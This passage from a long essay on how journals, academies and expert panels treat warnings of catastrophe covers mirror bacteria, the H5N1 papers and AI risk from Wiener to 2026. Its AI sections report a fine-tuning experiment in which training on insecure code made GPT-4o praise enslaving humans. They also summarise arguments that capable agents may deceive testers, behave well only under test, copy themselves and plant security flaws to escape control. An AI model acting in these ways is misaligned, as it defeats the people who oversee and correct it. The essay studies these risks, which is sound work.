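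The fund also paid for a two-day workshop at the National Academies in September 2025. Government agencies that sponsor academy studies may want a reassuring answer, but this sponsor existed because of the warning. None of the eight planning committee members had signed the article, and the workshop fell well short of endorsing the warning. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another thought it was too early to identify ways of reducing the risk. One speaker wrote, in slides published by the National Academies, that the hazard mostly depends on two suppositions: that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would probably not recognise it.

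The published volume is a record of the workshop's proceedings, not a consensus report. The opinions in it belong to the individual speakers and are not proof that the Academies accept or reject the danger.

### Is the danger overstated?

David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, told AAI that the article gave readers an inflated view of the danger, while the technical report was more reasoned. He wanted more discussion of possible immune responses and the many drugs that might help. Other critics pointed to glycans, the complex sugars on cell surfaces. Their handedness varies across natural species, so the immune system may already have ways of recognising some of those on a mirror bacterium, and *k* in the equation might not be so low. This objection deserves a direct test, because the argument is much weaker if immune systems can kill mirror bacteria quickly.

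The fullest published objection came from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) wrote that mirror organisms were "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group had taken nearly four years to make one large piece of a mirror protein, and researchers cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and provoke a milder immune response, and dozens are already in development as drugs.

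Zhu feared that a moratorium aimed at an organism that is still a long way off would also stop this work. The signers had said it should continue, so part of his objection is to a broader ban than the one they proposed. But the two sides disagree about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Zhu has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016 and thinks it could greatly speed up the search for drugs. Adamala sees it as the natural place to stop because she believes the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. If she is right, the precaution would hold back more research than the article suggests.

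Zhu proposed that governments wait until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, and then write rules for mirror organisms, which would still be much harder to make, rather than impose a moratorium. He compared an early ban to banning gene cloning long before anyone used it to make insulin. The comparison does little to support his case, because biologists did pause some cloning experiments in 1974, and cloning was still used to make insulin later.

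A checkpoint would preserve useful research, but it works only if it leaves governments enough time to act. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) argued the opposite case in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They see a rare chance to stop a global threat before it emerges. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe told Ireland that many people think it is too early for rules, and asked what signs would tell them that it no longer was. Zhu's checkpoint would at least provide such a sign.

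Experiments could test some of the disputed claims without anyone making a mirror organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to check whether immune systems would detect mirror molecules arranged as they would be on a bacterium. His organisation's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, which weakens Perrin's point about drugs.

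In an early laboratory study, *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, Kleinman and colleagues concluded that the immune system is poor at recognising mirror peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* objected that the ordinary peptides hadn't provoked a measurable response either. Without a response to the ordinary peptides, the experiment could not show that handedness made a difference.

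Zhu also suggested that mirror organisms may always have existed in nature, unnoticed. Finding them would be the best reassurance, because biologists would then have a natural record like the one physicists had for colliders.

### When the papers themselves were the danger

The warning about mirror bacteria gave little help to anyone who wanted to make them. In 2011 the editors of *Science* and *Nature* faced a harder decision, because the dangerous information was in the research papers they were considering. The papers were about the ability of H5N1 bird flu to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. The NIH had helped fund both projects.

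The American government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, which recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let somebody repeat the work. Its members judged that the harm from misuse could be catastrophic and outweighed the benefits of full publication. The board could not enforce its recommendation. The editors of *Science* replied that their decision would depend heavily on whether the government created a way to give the missing details to researchers who needed them.

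In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together a small group, mostly flu specialists, who preferred full publication after a delay. They saw no quick way to set up a system for sharing the details selectively.

The advisory board met again in late March, read revised versions of both papers and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, a board member who disagreed, complained to the NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May,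 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

By the time the board saw either paper, the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. Withholding the details was almost the only precaution left, and after months of discussion no one had found a workable way to do it.

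## How journals have treated warnings about AI

The bird flu papers described finished experiments, and the editors had to decide how much of them to print. Warnings about artificial intelligence mostly reached journals as arguments rather than experiments. *Science* printed one of the earliest warnings in 1960, but experiments that bear directly on that warning have appeared in leading journals only in the past few years.

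### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Science* published his essay in May 1960, a few months after he had given it as a lecture. He argued in four steps:

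1. Machines can learn. IBM had a program that chose its moves in checkers by scoring features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. It reviewed past games and changed the weight it gave each feature. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it.
2. As a machine learns, its designer loses track of how it reaches its decisions.
3. Machines act faster than people can understand them, so people may discover too late that they should have intervened.
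4. A machine pursues the goal it received, which may differ from what its owners wanted.

An off switch does not solve the third problem. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has working muscles but cannot stand because he can't sense the position of his body. To illustrate the fourth, he imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. The factory bankrupts its owner with unsold stock before the owner learns that he should have stopped it. A machine that had learned to fight from war games might win on points while destroying the country. He concluded that people had to check, before starting a machine, that its goal was "the purpose which we really desire".

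Wiener ended by urging people to imagine where the new machines might lead. He gave no probability of disaster and, unlike the biologists of 1974, did not ask anyone to stop any particular activity.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had lost to the checkers program, published his refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its core. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote, and it has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Samuel insisted, "Wiener to the contrary," that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in.

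Samuel later explained his reasoning to *Fortune*, as *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported. He said the checkers program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, using only techniques that a person could understand. He expected that machines would one day rewrite their own rules and design better machines, but only after people had shown them how. He concluded that people would always have to understand more than their machines did.

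Samuel was right that the program had no will, but Wiener's argument did not depend on its having one. The bottle factory ruins its owner simply by carrying out his instructions, and its surplus bottles are a good example of a subsidiary intention. The two men really disagreed about whether the person who writes the rules can foresee their consequences. Samuel's defeats at checkers support Wiener, since Samuel knew every rule in the program and still could not anticipate its play well enough to win.

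Samuel allowed one exception, a machine built like a brain from artificial neurons that adjust their own connections. He thought such a machine might act independently of people, but that this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck cited an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than a quintillion dollars, although the quantities and prices he lists come to only about ten billion. Today's leading AI systems are networks of artificial neurons that acquire their abilities by adjusting their connections, so Samuel's argument about written instructions does not cover them, even though they don't copy the brain.

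Wiener and Samuel did not persuade each other. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". That was fair for the first twenty years, when computers could do very little without detailed instructions.

### Two editorials in *Nature*

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to a loose group of scientists and celebrities who had warned about AI. ITIF (2016) singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking for "feverish hand-wringing" and argued that their alarmism could discourage investment.

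*Anticipating artificial intelligence*, an editorial in *Nature* in April 2016, said that machines better than people at everything might improve themselves "beyond our control", and that this extreme scenario "cannot be discounted". The editorial gave the scenario little space, however, and mainly complained that critics used it to dismiss every other concern, including mass surveillance, attacks on computer-run cities and weapons that choose their own targets. In *Artificial concerns?*, a piece for the bioethics site BioEdge, Symons called the editorial strident and quoted its warning that permanent mass unemployment was "perhaps all too real".

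By 2023 the people raising the alarm had changed. In May, a few months after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following month *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors, who in 2016 had defended concern about both distant and present dangers, now treated the two as competing for attention.

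The AI Now Institute, a research group whose director the editors had quoted, reprinted the editors' two main reasons. One was that the idea of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for it, which helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The other was that the debate let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and left out other communities.

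The claim about investment may reverse cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and faster development then made more people worry about catastrophe. It also accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it were very abstract and openly played down current harms.

The complaint about who dominates the debate is better founded. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, and her colleagues made a similar case in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, they cited an analysis that found authors with ties to the technology industry produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. Particle physicists had likewise judged the safety of their own colliders. Jecker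 pointed out that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a loan or parole. This is a good reason to invite more people into the discussion, but neither it nor the argument about investment is evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### The cost of being wrong

Within a month, Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that *Nature* had made a serious error of judgement. Huw Price was a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Matthew Connelly was its director, so both had a professional stake in the subject. They thought it absurd to suppose that people could not worry about two things at once. Their larger objection was that the editors had ignored the consequences of being wrong.

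Price and Connelly used the space shuttle *Challenger* as their example. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and the seven people on board died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the chance at about one in 100. Price and Connelly argued that *Nature* had set aside a warning from some of the leading scientists in the field without assembling comparable expertise on the other side, and that billions of lives were at stake instead of seven.

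They suggested commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. With eight billion people alive, a one in ten million chance of extinction means 800 expected deaths. The comparison is hard to apply because nobody has said what would count as one flight. It could be a year of AI development, the release of one model or the whole future of the technology, and the limit would mean something very different in each case.

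Price expanded the argument in *Royal Society Open Science* in May 2024, and added that Pascal's mugging, an objection about tiny probabilities, is irrelevant to AI because experts' estimates are "very far from tiny". In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI with human-level intelligence would lead to an outcome such as extinction. These answers are personal judgments, and researchers who build AI have no special record of predicting its effects on society. But even if they overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the chance would be one in 20,000, which means 400,000 expected deaths. That is enough to justify discussing and investigating the risk, which is most of what Price and Connelly wanted from *Nature*, though it does not show which precautions would be worth taking.

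The economist Tyler Cowen, who disagrees with people who expect AI to destroy humanity, also thought the editors had dismissed them "without engagement". In his Marginal Revolution post *Nature on AGI risk*, he told those people that they had lost the debate among scientists and would win it back only by publishing formal models in peer-reviewed journals instead of writing blog posts. This was good advice, but it assumed that they would have more than arguments to submit.

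### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The editors' headline implied that attention to a future disaster distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested this on members of the public.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Participants were randomly assigned to groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers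 had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If those headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in ratings compared with the control group.

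| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the likelihood that some would seem to be confirmed by chance. After that correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The drop of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction theory, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Calculated from the published figures, the largest drop compatible with the third experiment is about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

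This is good evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which readers who hear about extinction stop caring about bias, but it has clear limits. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public debate has gone on for years. They could also rate both dangers highly, while a government with one AI bill or a foundation with one budget may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts, which were the main concerns of *Nature*'s editors.

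### Policy articles in *Science*

In the spring of 2024, *Science* published two articles that treated loss of control as a serious problem for governments. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them.

The April article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), argued that an AI system that plans over long periods has an incentive to deceive people and evade their control if that helps it reach its goal. A sufficiently capable one might also behave well in a test and badly afterwards. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (CHAI, 2024), a summary from the Berkeley institute where Michael Cohen worked, explains that testers might have to give a system a real opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. The April article therefore proposed that governments forbid developers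 from building sufficiently capable planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to make them.

The warning about AI is hard to check. If good behaviour in a test proves nothing about a capable system, developers have no obvious way to show that the warning is wrong, so the case has to rest on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Mirror bacteria pose a similar problem, because the only complete test would be to make some.

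*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* appeared in October 2023 as a preprint, a manuscript made public before peer review, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper had 25 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

They described how people might lose control of AI. Developers reward an AI system for behaviour that only approximates what they want, so it may learn to pursue something else. Wiener's bottle factory illustrated the same problem, but with a goal written by a programmer instead of learned in training. The system might then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across networks as computer worms do, and exploit security flaws it had inserted in software. It might not need to do any of this, because companies and armies that feared falling behind could hand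 over important decisions voluntarily.

Bengio and colleagues admitted that researchers did not agree on how exactly the risks would arise. They nevertheless made specific requests:

- Major companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Developers should carry the burden of proving that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.
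- Companies should commit in advance to particular safeguards if their systems reach particular dangerous abilities.
- Governments should be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development.

These requests weaken the claim in *Nature* that talk of extinction undermines regulation, at least in this case, since the signers wanted much more regulation. They also rejected the choice the editors had offered, writing that addressing present harms and preparing for future ones "is not a question of either/or".

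Both articles were policy proposals. They gave the warning a prominent place in a leading journal, but neither reported new experimental evidence for it.

### An experiment with insecure code

In January 2026 *Nature* published a research paper by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They took GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful and harmless, and gave it extra training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the training data contained code with a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw.

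As the researchers expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers were "misaligned", meaning harmful in ways its developers did not intend. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

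The control experiments are the most informative part. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, so the flaws alone could not have caused the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned about the kind of assistant that would secretly add flaws to a user's code, and then behaved like that assistant in other situations.

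They also ruled out some simpler explanations and remedies. A model that had never been trained in good behaviour showed the same effect, so such training could not be the cause. The bad behaviour developed alongside the coding skill, so stopping the fine-tuning early was not a simple cure. Training on lists of numbers could also produce the effect if the lists came from a model instructed to be evil, which tended to choose numbers such as 666. A second study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in April 2026, found that numbers generated by a misaligned model could make another model misaligned even after the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations. Developers who inspect their training data may therefore miss the problem.

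Samuel had written that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. He could still say that GPT-4o's remarks about slavery came from the human writing it had learned from. But no programmer specified those remarks or wrote a rule that implied them, and the results surprised even researchers in the field.

These findings are far from evidence of catastrophe. For the disaster that Bengio and colleagues described to happen, an AI system would have to acquire a harmful goal, pursue it persistently, have the skill to achieve it and prevent people from correcting the system. The insecure-code experiment bears mainly on the first condition, and only partly, because the harmful behaviour that Betley and colleagues found was diffuse and not directed at any goal. The models gave alarming answers but did not act on them in the real world. Another AI model graded most of the answers, and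 the researchers acknowledged that their tests might not predict practical harm.

The biologists who tested recombinant DNA were reassured because they found that some steps needed for a disaster almost never happened. Betley and colleagues, by contrast, found that one step toward an AI disaster happens easily. Their result removes one reason for thinking such a disaster impossible, but it doesn't show how likely the other steps are.

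### Why journals get the evidence late

Betley and colleagues had released their first results as a preprint in February 2025, eleven months before the article in *Nature*. By the time the article appeared, other teams had produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips on extreme sports, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. OpenAI had also released newer models than any the group had tested.

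The article's references show where researchers in this field publish. Of the 42, 17 are preprints, 17 are conference papers and only five are journal articles. The preprints include several of the most relevant experiments, on models that fake obedience, scheme against their instructions or keep a harmful behaviour hidden throughout safety training.

There are good reasons to publish AI research outside journals. Computer scientists have long published mainly at conferences, and models change so quickly that a year's delay can make a result look old. AI companies also control the most capable models. They often describe how these models behave in reports released with the product, and they have little reason to delay a product for a journal's peer review.

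As a result, journals rarely give the first warning about an AI system or decide whether the public hears of it, but they can still improve the evidence. The article in *Nature* contained experiments that were not in the original preprint, including the one on the model that had not been trained in good behaviour. The journal also published the referees' reviews with the article. Readers in 1983 had no such record of what specialists had said about nuclear winter at their private meeting.

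Editorials can respond to news faster than the rest of a journal, but they usually get no outside review. A month after the statement on extinction, a *Nature* editorial told scientists to stop talking about doomsday. The journal's referees did not assess an experiment like the one on insecure code until long afterward.

Company reports are harder for journals to handle than preprints. Betley and colleagues put their data online and used some models that anyone can download, so a referee could rerun part of the work. When a company reports on a model it has not released, a referee can check the reasoning but has to trust the results.

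## How academies and expert panels have treated warnings about AI

Journal referees judge one manuscript at a time, while academies and expert panels usually have to assess all the evidence on a danger. AI researchers set up their own panel in 2008, when few people outside science fiction worried about losing control of AI.

### The 2009 panel at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired the study's panel, which AAAI asked to consider, among other things, the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, 19 of whom met at Asilomar for two days in February 2009.

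Horvitz and Selman (2009), in the interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they had chosen the meeting site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked its association with the biologists' 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, and hoped to write something as clear as the biologists' statement. But they thought their own situation was very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium to deal urgently with a new technique, whereas AI had progressed steadily for decades, and people in the field openly called the pace disappointing.

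One of the panel's three groups looked at the possibility of catastrophe. Its members discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel as a whole was sceptical about this and about large-scale loss of control. The group's discussions produced four main suggestions:

- Researchers should develop better ways to understand and verify how complex computer systems behave, so that fewer outcomes come as a surprise.
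- They should define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and study how likely its different versions are.
- Scientists should tell the public that the radical outcomes are unlikely, and explain why they feel comfortable.
- Everyone should pay more attention to short-term problems that somebody can act on.

The second and third suggestions fit together badly, because the panel wanted to reassure people about the probability of an event that some of its members thought nobody had properly defined. The interim report contains no argument that the probability is low. The nearest thing to one is the remark about slow progress, which is a good reason to expect a danger later rather than sooner but has no bearing on whether people could control a very capable system once they had built it.

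The members were bolder about dangers they could picture in detail. A second group warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about its victims and secretly did costly damage. The group knew of no such case but still recommended starting work on defences. It also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly. The third group considered who would be liable when an autonomous system made a harmful decision, such as one about medical treatment or targeting weapons.

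Selman recalled in his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had felt no great urgency. The warnings came from outside the field, and members found them too alarmist. He wrote that about five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally learning to see. Like the particle physicists, the members of the 2009 panel were judging their own field, and most of their confidence seems to have depended on how fast it was progressing.

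The panel also led to a much longer project. In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz traces the Stanford University study of the same name, known as AI100, to the work he commissioned in 2008. AI100 appoints a new panel about every five years. In 2016 the first "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Smith (2026), in *AIhub monthly digest*, announced the release of a new AI100 report in November 2026. Appointing regular panels is a sensible way to revise old judgments, but five years is a long time in this field. ChatGPT appeared about a year after the second report, so readers waited four more years for the next one.

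### What the National Academies have studied

By September 2026, worries about the newest AI models were prominent enough that the American academies published a summary of their own contribution, Kearney's *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (2026), which highlights four pieces of work.

| Year | Subject | Format | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI in scientific research | Group of experts convened by the National Academy of Sciences | Keeping to the norms of science |
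| 2025 | AI and the future of work | Consensus report | Effects on workers and jobs |
| 2025 | AI in the life sciences | Consensus report | Misuse of biological tools |
| 2026 | AI and cybersecurity | Rapid expert consultation | Attacks on computer systems |

The two items that come closest to catastrophic risk concern people using AI to do harm. The committee on the life sciences concluded that AI tools could strengthen American biosecurity but would need monitoring and safeguards against misuse. The cybersecurity experts expected AI to raise the risk of attacks in the near term, but thought it could improve security in the long run with investment and coordination.

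None of the four is a study of loss of control, and Kearney mentions no such study. He quotes Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, as saying that the Academies are "continually seeking opportunities" to explore how people can pursue AI safely, so the gap doesn't seem to come from a lack of interest in safety. It may come partly from how the Academies choose their work. A study usually needs a sponsor, and a federal agency can easily see why it should pay for advice about jobs, germs or hackers. Loss of control isn't so clearly any agency's responsibility. In 1983, by contrast, the Department of Defense was an obvious sponsor for a study of nuclear winter.

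Loss of control over AI is also an awkward subject for a committee that has to agree on a text. Experts on cybersecurity can start from past attacks, but a committee on loss of control would first have to agree on what the event would look like. The nuclear winter committee had the same problem and solved it by inventing a hypothetical war to use as a baseline.

The National Academy of Sciences also held a forum on AI with its British counterpart in London in June 2024, which the academy's *Science in the age of AI* (2025) summarises. Participants discussed AI as a tool for scientists, whether their results would still be transparent and reproducible, and who would have access to the tools.

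### Forty-two mathematicians write to the Royal Society

In November 2023, when the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Royal Society (2023) noted that senior people in the field, including some of its own Fellows, were warning of existential risk. It described the dangers in the news as ones that "may, or may not, emerge". After the summit, it joined three other British academies in *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023), which called for systems to reduce both the immediate harms of AI and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". Five months earlier, the editors of *Nature* had treated the two as competing for attention.

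In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* of 16 September 2026, addressed to the Royal Society's president, 42 mathematicians expressed "extreme concern" about how fast AI was developing and what this might mean for humanity. All were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Society. According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026), they wanted the Society to declare the pace of development an emergency. Kovalenko (2026), in *Mathematicians Speak of an Extraordinary Threat from AI*, a summary in Ukrainian, adds that they asked it to use its authority to put this assessment to the government and the media.

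The signers based their alarm on progress they had seen themselves. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, quotes them as saying that over the previous three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open research problems. She also notes that AI executives had warned of a 10% chance that the technology would lead to human extinction within a decade.

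In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) explained why mathematicians in particular should speak up. People who hear about existential risk, Green wrote, often ask whether they have heard it all before, or whether AI companies are hyping their products. Mathematicians could see for themselves how fast the models were improving, without relying on what the companies said.

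To make that independence credible, the organisers left out anyone with significant ties to an AI company. The rule excluded Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, who published Green's post on his blog. Tao is a Fellow and supports the letter, but he has collaborated with the industry several times. The National Research Council did the opposite for its 1985 report on nuclear winter, giving committee seats to three scientists who had helped write the original papers. Leaving out people with industry ties makes a warning harder to dismiss as self-interested, but it also excludes some of those who know the systems best.

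The signers were very well qualified to judge one part of the danger, the growing skill of AI systems. When a model solves a problem they have failed to solve, they can check the proof and confirm that the ability is real. But their training gives them no special insight into what goals a model has or whether its developers could correct it. Ephraim Anderson had made a similar complaint about the molecular biologists at Asilomar.

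The signers also had a stake, though a different one from the companies', because the same models threaten their profession. This makes it hard to tell how much of the support for the letter came from fear for humanity and how much from fear for mathematics, though it doesn't make the signers wrong about the speed of progress. Other mathematicians could add their names through a companion page, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), which almost 200 people had signed by the next day. Luckhurst counted another 500 endorsements by mid-November.

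### A conference in answer

Six weeks after the letter, the Royal Society hosted a one-day meeting called "Mathematics in the age of AI". About 300 people attended, some standing, and at least 700 more watched online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Green and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating convened the meeting in response to recent events in mathematics. Green opened by saying that mathematics might be entering a golden age, but that "much of what we value is under threat".

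The Society released a summary note on 16 November. *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post by Number 10 on the computer scientist Richard DeMillo's blog, reprints the Society's description of the note. According to that description, speakers considered the use of AI to discover and check proofs, publishing, recognition, research culture, the importance of human understanding and the prospects of young researchers. The list doesn't include extinction. The Society presented the note as a record of the range of views at the meeting, so the note doesn't commit the Society to any of them.

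Luckhurst wrote that it was unclear whether a conference was the response the signers had in mind. It was not a declaration of emergency, and Nurse does not appear to have answered the request in public. The Society was at least partly addressing the letter, however, since Green had publicised it and then helped to run the conference.

The request itself may have been part of the difficulty. The signers wanted the Society to announce a conclusion on the word of 42 members from one discipline, but an academy's authority comes from having examined a question. When Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll wrote to the National Academy of Sciences in 1973, they asked for a study committee, which any academy can provide. It met nine months later and soon produced a call for a moratorium. But committees are slow, and the mathematicians were alarmed by what had happened in three months. Someone who believes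 the danger is growing that fast could reasonably object to waiting for a consensus report.

### Panels that governments set up

Governments have also created two bodies that fall between an academy committee and an international negotiation. The older one grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, where governments agreed to support a review of AI safety science led by Yoshua Bengio, a signer of the 2024 articles in *Science*. The review's second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026.

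More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development advised on the drafts, but Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, and the writers had the final say over its contents. The report makes no policy recommendations, so the writers did not have to agree on what anyone should do.

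Where experts disagree, Bengio's group describes the disagreement, whereas a National Academies committee normally works towards a text that all its members can accept. On loss of control, Bengio's group wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for it but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They were also concerned that models were getting better at telling a test from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. They reported that some experts think loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough, or severe enough, to deserve serious attention.

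The 2009 panel, by contrast, advised scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Bengio's group gives a more honest picture of what experts think, but a minister deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile can do little with a range that starts at "implausible". The nuclear winter committee had the same problem with its smoke estimates, but it could at least name the measurements that would narrow them.

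The second body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years and do not represent their governments. Scientists applied through an open call, the Secretary-General proposed a list, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Like Bengio's group, the panel assesses existing research without telling governments what to do. It published a preliminary report in July 2026.

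The UN General Assembly approved the AI panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, therefore opposed the panel, as some nuclear-armed states had opposed the UN panel on nuclear war. The members' independence from governments may help their findings gain acceptance in other countries, but they cannot make a company show them an unreleased model.

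### How much does agreement among experts prove?

All of these bodies depend to some extent on pooling people's judgments. Pooling works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. It works badly when they share the same ones. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the probability of a disaster, and that ρ measures how closely their errors move together, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Their average is then about as reliable as the average of

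*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

fully independent experts.

If ρ is 0.3, a moderate figure chosen for illustration, the 25 members of the 2009 panel would be equivalent to about three independent experts, and so would 42 mathematicians. Adding 500 more mathematicians would raise the figure only from 3.2 to 3.3. Lowering ρ would help more, and this means asking people who have different training, rely on different evidence and don't all read the same arguments. This is a good reason for the UN's limits on nationality and employer, though two AI researchers from different countries may still have learned their assumptions from the same papers.

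Some pollsters use a more careful procedure called the Delphi method. Experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the exchange of reasons can correct simple mistakes. But answers that converge are not necessarily closer to the truth, since participants may just be moving towards the middle. If everyone has overlooked the same thing, as the Academy's 1975 committee overlooked smoke, another round is unlikely to reveal it.

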